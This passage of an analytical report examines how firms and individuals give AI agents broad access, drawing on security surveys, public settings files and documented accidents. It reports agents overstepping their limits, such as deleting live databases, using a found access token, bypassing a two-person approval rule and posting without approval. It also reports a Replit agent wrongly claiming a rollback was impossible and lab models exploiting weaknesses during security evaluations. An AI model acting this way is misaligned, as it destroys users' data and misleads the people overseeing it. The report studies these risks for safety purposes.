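|---|---|---|
| 1–49 employees | 93% | 18% |
| 50–249 employees | 5% | 16% |
| 250 or more employees | 2% | 67% |

Large firms are much more likely to use AI, but the small firms that use it outnumber the large ones by about 60 to 1. Large firms still employ two thirds of the people who work at firms using AI. The calculation assumes that adoption is about 23% throughout the smallest group of firms, and it does not show how many of these people use AI themselves. If agents follow the same pattern, the typical principal will appear to be a small firm in a count of firms, but a large one in a count of employees.

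### Why the size gradient does not measure carelessness

A higher adoption rate gives large firms more opportunities to delegate recklessly, but it doesn't show how often adopters do so. If 10% of adopters of every size delegated recklessly, and agents were as common as AI is in the Census Bureau's figures, about 41 of every 1,000 firms with at least 250 employees would be reckless, compared with 23 of every 1,000 firms with one to four employees. That gap would come entirely from the difference in adoption. If only 5% of adopters among the large firms were reckless, their count would fall to about 20, below that of the small firms.

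The reasons firms adopt AI do not show how careful they are either. The ONS found in earlier research that firms with stronger management practices were more likely to adopt advanced technologies, including AI. If these firms also control their agents better, high adoption among large firms could come with more care. Half of the small and medium-sized businesses in an OECD survey named a skills shortage as their main barrier to AI, according to The Next Web. Some businesses without those skills will adopt agents anyway, and they may use them less carefully.

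Many of the AI users DSIT interviewed said they had adopted AI mainly to stay competitive. A large technology business called it "imperative to survival", and a small business-services firm said it had to use AI to compete. These interviews suggest that both large and small firms feel competitive pressure to adopt AI, which may tempt them to skip precautions.

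## Which organisations give agents more access than they need

High adoption among large firms contributes to reckless delegation only if many of those firms are also careless. In surveys paid for by several security companies in late 2025 and 2026, most firms gave agents broad access, and many believed they did not. It is much harder to tell whether large firms are more careless than small ones, because hardly any of the published results compare firms by size. No survey included hobbyists.

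### How firms decide what agents can reach

The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at enterprises, a term that usually means large organisations. Cequence, which sells security for software connections and protection against bots, commissioned the survey. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% of the leaders were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. The leaders also described how their agents got that access:

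- 32.7% gave agents only the access their task required.
- 38.1% gave broad standing access and reviewed it periodically.
- 7.9% gave broad access and rarely or never reviewed it.
- Nearly 11% gave agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them.
- Almost 9% had no consistent process.

About 67% therefore did not follow least privilege. Since 94% were confident, at least 61% were confident and also gave agents more access than they needed. Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, thinks this confidence usually comes from having a policy. Staff agree to follow the rules, but most firms lack the technical controls to enforce them.

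SecureWorld describes the 33% as the only firms that had done the work to justify their confidence. But EMA relied on leaders' own accounts and did not inspect their systems, so the figure may be too high. The other 67% are not all reckless, since a firm can give an agent broad access inside a sandbox or require approval for dangerous actions.

One reason for the broad access is that agents often use an identity that a firm created for someone or something else. In a January survey, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, questioned 228 IT and security professionals (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*). Only 18% said an agent's access usually depended on its own permissions. For 23% it depended on the permissions of the person making the request, and for 11% on a shared account. Another 25% used predefined rules, 4% set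 no explicit limits and 16% were unsure.

If an agent works under a finance director's account, it may be able to approve payments even when its only task is to summarise invoices. Setting up a separate identity for the agent takes effort. In Baron's survey, 27% of respondents estimated that handling logins and credentials for a typical agent took at least four days of engineering work. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions may be ways to avoid this work.

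One of the survey's best-known figures is weaker than it sounds. Although 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than necessary, most of them (53% of the sample) only "somewhat" agreed. The statement was also about agents in general, so respondents could agree without knowing of any such agent at their own firm. 18% said their organisation used no agents.

The other figure is in the title of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). It covers everyone in the survey except the 32% who could distinguish the two "very clearly", so some of the remaining 68% may have been able to tell them apart fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them.

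### Agents that go beyond their intended limits

An agent can go beyond what its owner intended only if its permissions allow the action or it finds a way around them. Reports of agents overstepping are therefore indirect evidence of broad access. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, gives the example of a purchasing agent that is meant only to research suppliers but asks one for a quote.

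The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and that 47% had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The figures come from the Alliance's survey of 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025, which Zenity commissioned.

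According to the fuller wording in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 53% of respondents said agents exceeded their permissions "occasionally or sometimes". Only 8% said this never happened. The other 39% presumably gave another answer, such as "often", "rarely" or "don't know". Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described violations as routine at nine in ten organisations, apparently counting everyone who did not answer "never".

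Token Security, which sells identity controls for agents, commissioned a survey of 418 professionals in January 2026. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. That is 18 percentage points more than in the Zenity survey a few months earlier, too large a difference to be explained by chance. Incidents may have become more common, but the two surveys also asked different people and may have defined incidents differently. In *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, published on Token Security's website, Simko (2026) writes that the 65% also covers incidents involving an "autonomous workflow".

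The 82% in the title is the share of organisations that had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year. It shows that security teams often miss agents, but not that 82% of organisations still had unknown agents when they answered the survey.

Simko also writes that one in three enterprises reported financial losses from agent incidents. This is based on a figure of 35%, which seems to cover only organisations that had an incident. If so, about 23% of all organisations reported losses (35% of the 65% that had an incident).

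In the same survey, just over half of firms let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had a person review riskier actions, while 13% ran agents fully autonomously. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38% of respondents said the action needed human approval, and 24% said it had to be logged, which helps investigators afterwards but does not stop the action. Only 11% blocked it automatically.

In EMA's survey, agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of enterprises. At 29%, these actions caused measurable harm, such as lost money or exposed data, while the other 36% caught them before they did damage. Only 32% could detect and contain such actions automatically within minutes, and 55% needed hours and manual work.

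### Teleport's comparison of incident rates

Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access controls for computer infrastructure, commissioned interviews with 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders in December 2025. Among organisations that gave AI excessive permissions, 76% had had an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to what each task needed.

However, Teleport's overall incident rate of 59% combines the 35% of organisations that had a confirmed incident with another 24% that only suspected one (Pitts, *2026 Research*, 2026).

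The comparison by access level seems to include suspected incidents too. Let *p* be the share of organisations that gave AI excessive permissions. If the two groups' rates combine to give the overall rate, then

0.76*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*) = 0.59

which gives a *p* of about 71%. This is very close to the 70% of respondents who said that AI often had more access than a human in the same role, so Teleport probably used that question to divide the groups.

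On these figures, about 146 organisations had excessive permissions and 59 did not. About 111 of the first group and 10 of the second had a confirmed or suspected incident. If every suspected incident was in the first group and was a false alarm, that group's rate would fall from 76% to about 42%, which is still two and a half times the other group's rate. Counting suspected incidents therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

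But the gap doesn't show that least privilege would prevent most incidents. An incident gives a firm's leader good reason to conclude that the AI had too much access, and leaders of firms without incidents may never have checked. Firms that use AI for more complex work may also have both broader permissions and more incidents.

Organisations that were confident about their AI had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Pitts suggests this is because the confident firms have deployed more complex agents. That difference could also explain part of the gap between firms with broad and narrow permissions.

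Teleport's measure of excess is also loose, because an agent can have more access than a human without having more than its task requires. A monitoring agent, for example, may need to read the records of every server, although no single employee does. The survey also covered more than agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure included chat tools for technical staff, compliance automation and incident detection.

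### A rough recklessness rate for organisations

None of these surveys covered every condition for reckless delegation, but combining them gives a rough range for the share of organisations that have delegated recklessly at least once.

In EMA's survey, 67% of respondents gave agents broader access than least privilege allows, and 13% of Token Security's respondents ran agents fully autonomously. If the two practices are unrelated, about 9% of organisations do both, which is a low estimate of how many delegate recklessly. A high estimate is 29%, the share of enterprises in EMA's survey where an agent's unintended action caused harm. At those enterprises, an agent could reach something valuable and no check stopped it in time.

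The recklessness rate among established organisations may therefore be between 10% and 30%. It could be lower, because a good safeguard sometimes fails and a firm can often undo the damage. It could also be higher, because some firms that require human approval have reviewers who approve everything, and others have agents they don't know about. An organisation counts as reckless here if it has even one badly controlled agent, so the share of agents that are badly controlled could be much smaller.

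### Who answered the surveys

These surveys cannot show whether established organisations are more careless than hobbyists, because they did not survey hobbyists. Teleport interviewed people only at organisations with at least 500 employees, and EMA surveyed enterprises. The Cloud Security Alliance's respondents worked at organisations of "various sizes", but all were IT or security professionals, whom very small firms rarely employ. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026), only 3% of the people most responsible for cyber security at the micro businesses surveyed, the smallest size class, had a specific IT role.

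Results by company size are scarce even among the firms that took part:

- Baron's full report compares no results by size.
- Pitts says that Teleport's full report breaks down incident rates by industry.
- Zenity says that its full report shows how the number of unsanctioned agents changes with organisation size, but its public summary leaves out the figures.
- Strata Identity, which commissioned another Cloud Security Alliance survey in autumn 2025, advertises breakdowns by organisation size in its downloadable report.

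A count of unsanctioned agents would not settle the matter anyway, because firms with more staff will usually have more of them.

The identity company Okta surveyed 292 executives and 492 office workers at companies of all sizes in March 2026, but *AI Agents at Work 2026* compares results by country, not by company size. It found that 52% of the workers had used an AI tool at work without approval. Of those, 80% said that using their own account was easier, and 78% said that their team considered it normal. Of all the workers surveyed, 16% had given an AI tool a login credential or password.

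These figures suggest that many employees of established companies treat AI as casually as people do at home. But all the workers in the sample already used AI, so it excludes the most cautious. Also, many of the unapproved tools were chatbots or writing assistants, which cannot do much unless someone connects them to other systems.

### What counted as an incident

The surveys give similar incident rates, but they measured different things:

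| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Incident involving an agent in the past year | 65% |
| EMA, for Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | Agent acted outside its intended scope, including near misses | 65% |
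| Teleport | 205 infrastructure and security leaders | Confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% |
| Okta | 292 executives | AI-related security issue or close call in the past year | 58% |

A near miss may be evidence of good control, since someone or something stopped the agent in time. The confirmed figures are much lower. In Teleport's survey, 35% had a confirmed incident, and in EMA's, 29% had an unintended action that caused harm.

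Every sponsor in the table sells products that address the problem it paid to measure. Zenity and Token Security also helped write their questionnaires, although the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. A sponsor can influence the results through the questions it chooses and the figures it promotes. For example, Simko moves from the survey's findings to the claim that identity is "the only control plane that works", and then to Token Security's product.

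Okta's summary overstates one of its results in a similar way. Only 34% of executives said their organisation always applied the same security controls to AI agents as to people. Okta concludes that nearly two thirds apply weaker controls to agents, but where the controls differ, those for agents may be stricter.

The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the sponsors' interest doesn't make the broad finding false. Most of EMA's respondents described wider access than least privilege allows, even though security professionals have some reason to play down problems at their own firms.

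### Why firms with many agents have more incidents

Counting whole organisations makes firms with many agents look worse, just as it does firms with many staff. Suppose every agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year. A hobbyist with one agent has a 1% risk. If a firm has 100 agents whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes an incident is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The firm's risk is 63 times the hobbyist's, although its agents are no more dangerous. To cut its yearly risk to 1%, the firm would have to make each agent about 100 times safer.

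A firm that runs many agents is more likely to have at least one act outside its intended scope than a hobbyist with a single, equally risky agent. In EMA's survey, more than 43% of organisations ran between six and 20 agents, and nearly 40% ran more than 20. Overall, 65% of organisations in the survey had at least one agent act outside its scope. A firm with 20 agents would have a 65% chance of this if each agent had about a 5% chance, and a firm with six agents would if each had about a 16% chance. A hobbyist with one such agent would have only a 5% or 16% chance.

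The calculation assumes that one agent's failure does not make another's more likely. But agents at the same firm often share credentials, and 43% of Baron's respondents said that agents used shared or generic accounts. If 100 agents depend on one account, they may all fail together when someone steals its password. The firm then has fewer separate incidents than the calculation predicts, but each one can be much worse.

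Large firms may also notice more of their incidents. A company that keeps logs can discover that an agent read the wrong customer's file, while a hobbyist may never find out. Even so, 46% of the enterprises EMA surveyed could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done over the past 30 days.

### Official data on safeguards by firm size

Government statistics avoid several of these faults. For the Cyber Security Breaches Survey, researchers interviewed people at 2,112 British businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* explains that they used random sampling and included very small businesses, which many other surveys leave out even though most businesses are very small.

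The survey covered AI safeguards for the first time. Among businesses that were using AI, adopting it or considering it, 24% had security practices to manage its risks. Another 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to do so.

The 24% may understate the share of AI users with safeguards, because some of these businesses did not use AI yet. The group made up about 31% of all businesses, so those with safeguards were about 7.4% of all businesses (24% of 31%). About 21% of all businesses had adopted AI. Even if every business with safeguards was among them, only about 35% of adopters had safeguards, and nearly two thirds had none or didn't know of any.

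DSIT's main report does not split this result by firm size, although it does so for many general safeguards:

| Share of businesses | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal cyber security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Staff training on cyber security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Review of risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |

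Large businesses are also more likely to use controls that directly affect access. About 96% of them restrict administrator rights to specific users, compared with 73% of businesses overall. Ninety per cent require two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity as well as a password), compared with 43% of micro businesses.

This is the best evidence that larger organisations take more care, and it fits the argument about gates in large organisations. But a firm can restrict its staff and still give an agent an administrator's account. Only 22% of Baron's respondents said their organisation applied its access rules very consistently to agents. Large firms may have better safeguards than small ones but not always apply them to agents.

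Some small firms also protect themselves by limiting their use of AI. One small business told DSIT's interviewers that its only AI was a tightly restricted chatbot on its website. Another wanted AI to have something like an accountant's qualification before it could access the company's spreadsheets. A firm like this may face little risk even without a written AI policy, because its AI can access almost nothing.

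The last row of the table shows why incident rates are a poor measure of carelessness. Large businesses have more of every safeguard listed, but they also notice more breaches. DSIT suggests that smaller organisations may be worse at identifying and reporting them. Large businesses also have more staff whom criminals can target with fraudulent emails, by far the most common type of attack. Higher incident rates at large firms that use agents could have the same causes.

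### What public configuration files show

Surveys depend on what people say about their agents, but some developers publish their actual settings. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public projects on GitHub. Each file lists what the agent may do without asking:

- 22.2% allowed the agent to delete files.
- 19.7% allowed it to send code changes to a shared online copy of a project.
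- 14.5% allowed it to run any program written in Python.
- 2.6% allowed it to open a command shell, from which it could run any command.

Only 1.1% of the files had a rule that blocked anything. Some users may not have realised how much they had allowed. For example, 29% of the files permitted a common file-search command that can also run other programs.

UpGuard treats each file as a separate user, but one developer may have published several. Developers normally keep this type of file private, so those who published theirs may be less careful than most. The files also do not show whether the agent was in a sandbox or what else was on the computer.

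UpGuard did not separate company projects from personal ones, and the two overlap. An agent allowed to send code from a hobby project may also be able to change the developer's other projects, including an employer's.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%) set explicit permissions, compared with about 33% of the 24,436 files that control automated tasks on GitHub. This suggests that developers have not carried over an established security habit to agents.

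However, a file without permissions is not necessarily dangerous, because the agent may use cautious default settings. Some of the files were probably also of a kind that doesn't normally contain permissions. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) distinguishes configuration files, which can contain permissions, from files that give the agent written instructions. The sample of 6,145 included several hundred sets of rules and instructions for the coding tools Cursor and Copilot.

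Written instructions can make developers feel safer than they are. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and identified 870 security rules. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules matched a control built into the software, depending on how exact the match had to be. A built-in control can block a particular command, but none can check whether the agent is about to publish a password, so the developer has to add another tool or trust the model to follow the instruction.

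Yan tested whether a suitable control existed, not whether developers had switched it on, so the share of rules that the software enforced could be even lower. Developers can't see from the instruction file which rules are backed by a control. A conscientious developer, whether at a bank or self-employed, could therefore write a long list of prohibitions and still have no adequate check.

Nobody has yet published a scan that compares company and personal projects. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* suggests using permission settings to compare projects that give agents a lot of freedom with those that supervise them closely. Researchers could also sort these projects by whether an individual or an organisation owns them.

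The comparison would need care, because companies keep much of their code private and an organisation's GitHub account may belong to a few volunteers. Companies can also set limits centrally for all staff. These limits would not appear in a project's own files, so a scan could make a well-controlled company look as careless as a hobbyist with the same project settings.

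## What agent accidents show about who deployed them

Surveys and settings files show how much access people give their agents, while accounts of accidents also show what an agent did with that access and why nothing stopped it. The best-documented accidents since mid-2025 involve users ranging from people working alone to Amazon and Meta.

### Amazon and Meta

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, took down part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division. According to a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours. AWS had revenue of $35.6 billion that quarter, so it could easily afford security staff.

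Amazon denied that AI was to blame and attributed the outage to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions given to a person or program). It said the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

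Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the permissions. But its explanation that the agent had broader permissions than anyone intended still supports the view that delegation caused the outage. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says instead that Kiro bypassed an existing rule requiring two people to approve such changes. Either way, it seems that no second person reviewed the deletion.

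The Financial Times reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. In March 2026 Amazon acknowledged another incident, in its online shop, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

Bad advice also led to Meta's accident in early 2026. As The Information first reported, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, and the colleague followed its advice. This gave some employees access to sensitive company and user data they had no permission to see. The exposure lasted nearly two hours, and Meta gave it the second-highest rating on its severity scale, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused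 a serious security incident at Meta*.

Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson also said that the agent had only answered a question and that the employee knew they were dealing with a bot (quoted in Futurism). Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* notes that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified causes.

The Meta case is therefore weak evidence of reckless delegation. The agent should have asked before posting, but posting on a forum is a minor power. The data was exposed only when a person with much greater access acted on the post, and bad advice from a human colleague could have had the same result.

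### Three founders who lost their databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an agent made by the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback feature restored the data, as Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) recount in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*.

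Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and Replit's product let an agent doing development work reach live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this "should never be possible". SFist (2025) reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. The most important missing safeguard was therefore one that Replit had left out of its product. A large company using the product in the same way could have had the same accident.

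Alexey Grigorev had more control over his accident. He runs DataTalks.Club, whose courses have taught more than 100,000 people, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he combined the two to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how the accident unfolded. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes them according to a written plan. Terraform keeps a list of what already exists, but Grigorev had left that list on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

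Grigorev then copied the files from his old computer, including the original list, and the agent started using it. That list included the whole course platform. When the agent proposed having Terraform delete everything on the list, Grigorev thought this sounded logical and did not intervene. Terraform deleted the platform, two and a half years of students' work and all the automatic backups.

AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He called the accident his own fault. He now reviews every Terraform plan, runs the commands himself, and has set up separate backups that the system tests every night. Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, so a lack of technical knowledge does not explain the accident. He had stopped the agent once that evening but trusted it the second time because its reasoning seemed sensible.

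On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, calls it a small business in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. While working in a test environment, the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups that PocketOS could see were on the same volume.

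PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's account with its hosting provider, Railway. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token and did not warn him how much this one could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab of Railway replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that Railway did not make it obvious which to choose. Both agree that the token had far more access than it needed, and that Railway carried out the deletion immediately with no way to undo it.

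The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild the missing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database from its own disaster backups. It also now gives customers 48 hours to reverse any deletion.

### Accidents on personal computers

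People working on their own computers may have no provider with a backup. In one incident that Wang and colleagues studied, someone asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files, and it erased an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed. In another, a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared while Anthropic's Claude Cowork was tidying a user's desktop. Crane mentions a Cursor user who lost a dissertation and the computer's operating system after asking the agent to find duplicate articles.

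These users fit the description of careless hobbyists fairly well. They mostly harmed themselves, so the judgment-proof problem does not explain why they took so little care. They may not have known that an agent asked to tidy one folder could delete files elsewhere.

A professional team can also suffer a permanent loss. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware report that an unsupervised agent deleted the entire edit of a television show weeks before the show's release. The backup had failed, so the team had to edit the show again.

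### Near-accidents at Anthropic

Anthropic has much more money and technical expertise than any of these founders. In August 2026 Anthropic described three actions that auto mode's classifier had blocked during its own staff's use of Claude Code:

- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster of computers). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips.
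- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account.

The first case suggests that the agent's credentials reached far beyond a single employee's work. Anthropic was not necessarily reckless, because the classifier stopped the action. But the classifier sometimes misses such actions and could have missed this one. Anthropic chose these examples to promote auto mode, and they include only actions that the classifier caught.

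Even the leading labs have had trouble containing agents in tests. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI exploited weaknesses during internal security evaluations.

### Was delegation the cause?

The table compares the six accidents with the most detail and the largest of Anthropic's near-accidents.

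| Deployer | Size and money | What the agent could reach | Missing check | Damage | How it ended | Was delegation the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Lemkin, July 2025 | One entrepreneur testing a product | His app's live database | Separation of development and live data | Records of over 1,200 executives deleted | Replit's rollback restored them | Yes, but mainly because of the product's design |
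| AWS, December 2025 | Revenue of $35.6 billion a quarter | A live cloud service | Narrower permissions and a second reviewer | 13-hour outage of one service in one region | AWS restored the service | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Founder-run course platform | All its cloud systems | Review of commands and a separate backup | Two and a half years of students' work deleted | AWS restored it after 24 hours | Yes |
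| Meta, early 2026 | One of the largest technology companies | An internal forum | Approval before posting and a check on the advice | Sensitive data open to unauthorised staff for almost two hours | The exposure ended, with no evidence of misuse | Only partly |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Small software business | Its whole hosting account | A narrower token and a delay before deletion | Live database deleted and customers' bookings missing | Railway recovered the data | Yes, although PocketOS did not know how much the token allowed |
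| Antigravity user | One person | A whole drive | A limit to the project's folder | Drive partition erased | Recovery mostly failed | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026 (near-accident) | Leading AI lab | About 2,000 pods | None, because the classifier blocked the action | None | Nothing to undo | Access was broad, but the check worked |

Kaya and colleagues point out that in the three database cases, instructions to the agent failed and the data survived because of something the agent could not reach. For Grigorev and Crane, this was a copy they did not know existed. Their delegation was still reckless, and they recovered their data partly through luck.

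Kaya and colleagues also tested ordinary backups by running 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, on four database systems. The minimum backups that the systems' makers recommend were enough to reverse every loss of protected data.

In a separate experiment, Kaya and colleagues gave agents limited permissions but left an administrator's password in one of the database tables. Agents used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but most never came across it. One model used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. These were small models that can run on local computers, so the rates may not apply to leading models. But the experiment shows how PocketOS could have had the same accident even if it had limited the agent's own permissions, because the agent could reach a more powerful credential.

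### What incident databases record

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures, but none of the main studies of agent incidents counts them by the deployer's size or wealth.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses. In 92 of these, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of the 92 caused real harm. But the public reports did not establish what tools the agent had access to in any of the 487 records. In 390, they did not show whether safeguards had worked, and they rarely showed whether anyone could reverse the action. The registry therefore cannot show how many of the people or organizations that deployed these agents, large or small, delegated recklessly.

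Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them by how the interaction between people and the AI system broke down. In 242 of them, the system was acting largely on its own. The most common problem overall, found in 261 incidents, was that the system went beyond what the user had asked for. Wang and colleagues warn that their figures describe what people reported, not how often such failures occur.

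They also checked a sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had left out, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, about 230 of the excluded records would have qualified, so the study probably missed about a quarter of the relevant incidents in the two databases. Many more accidents never reach a database.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closest to a count by deployer, linking 1,901 AI incidents to companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. But the figures don't separate companies that provide an AI system from those that deploy it, so an accident caused by a hobbyist using an OpenAI product could be counted as OpenAI's. According to the study, incident databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

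Individual entries can be out of date too. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary, lists "significant data loss", although Railway has since recovered the data.

### Why the record is not a rate

Calculating a group's accident rate requires the number of accidents it had and the number of agent users in it. Incident databases provide neither figure. The surveys of security professionals at least included firms that had no incidents.

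Suppose 10,000 hobbyists and 500 large firms use agents, and 2% of each group have an accident in a year. That makes 200 accidents among the hobbyists and 10 among the firms. If 1% of the hobbyists' accidents and half of the firms' become public, the public record will show two accidents by hobbyists and five by large firms.

Large firms caused fewer than 5% of the accidents but account for most of those on record. Dividing the recorded accidents by the size of each group is even more misleading. Hobbyists and large firms have the same true accident rate, but their apparent rates are 0.02% and 1%, so the firms look 50 times as accident-prone.

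Very different accident rates among the hobbyists could produce the same two reports:

| Hobbyists' true accident rate | Accidents | Share that become public | Accidents in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 2% | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

The hobbyists could therefore be ten times as accident-prone as the firms or a tenth as accident-prone. Nobody can tell which from the record without knowing what share of each group's accidents become public.

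Modest differences in reporting can compound into a large gap. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six stages between an accident and a database entry. Someone must notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause and keep a record of it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If half of hobbyists' accidents and 90% of large firms' accidents get through each stage, the database will include 1.6% of the hobbyists' accidents (0.5⁶) and 53% of the firms' (0.9⁶).

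Hobbyists may not notice many of the accidents their agents cause. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents left no usable account of their actions in at least 20% of the trials in which they caused damage, so someone without a company's logs might never learn of the problem.

The way accidents become public also biases the record. The Financial Times and The Information learned of the AWS and Meta accidents from people or documents inside the companies, and both have reporters who follow large technology firms closely. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane published their own accounts, and Lemkin and Grigorev already had large audiences. A bookkeeper whose agent deletes a client's accounts probably has neither an audience nor an interested reporter. The same may be true of a medium-sized manufacturer, which also has good reason to keep quiet.

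Large firms can also hide accidents. No customer asked about the AWS outage, so it might have stayed secret if employees had not talked to a newspaper. Reporting may also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, but individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine.

### What the cases establish

Money and security staff have not always kept organizations from giving AI agents too much access. AWS had plenty of money and expertise, yet Kiro had permission to delete a live environment. Anthropic's own agent came close to shutting down training jobs on hundreds of chips. These cases are well documented, but there are too few of them to show how common the problem is.

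A lack of money doesn't explain the small firms' accidents very well either. Grigorev saved at most $10 a month by combining his systems. Crane was already paying for one of the most expensive models but didn't know what the token allowed. Better information about the token would have helped PocketOS more than a larger budget, although a security specialist might have noticed the problem.

Resources may have made more difference to the consequences. AWS's accident affected one minor service in one region, probably because AWS keeps its services and regions separate. AWS was also able to require peer review for all its engineers afterwards. Lemkin and Crane depended on their vendors to recover the data and fix the underlying weakness. The Antigravity user permanently lost most of the files.

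## How many reckless delegators there are against how much they hand over

We cannot tell from the accident record whether small principals are more careless than large ones. Even if they are much more careless, large firms could still account for most of the access that careless principals hand over, because each large firm has far more access to give.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. Of one million hobbyists, 5% use agents, and 40% of those users delegate recklessly. Of 10,000 large firms, 60% use agents, and 10% of those delegate recklessly. Each hobbyist has one unit of resources that an agent could reach, and each large firm has 10,000.

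| | Hobbyists | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Principals (*N*) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Adoption rate (*a*) | 5% | 60% |
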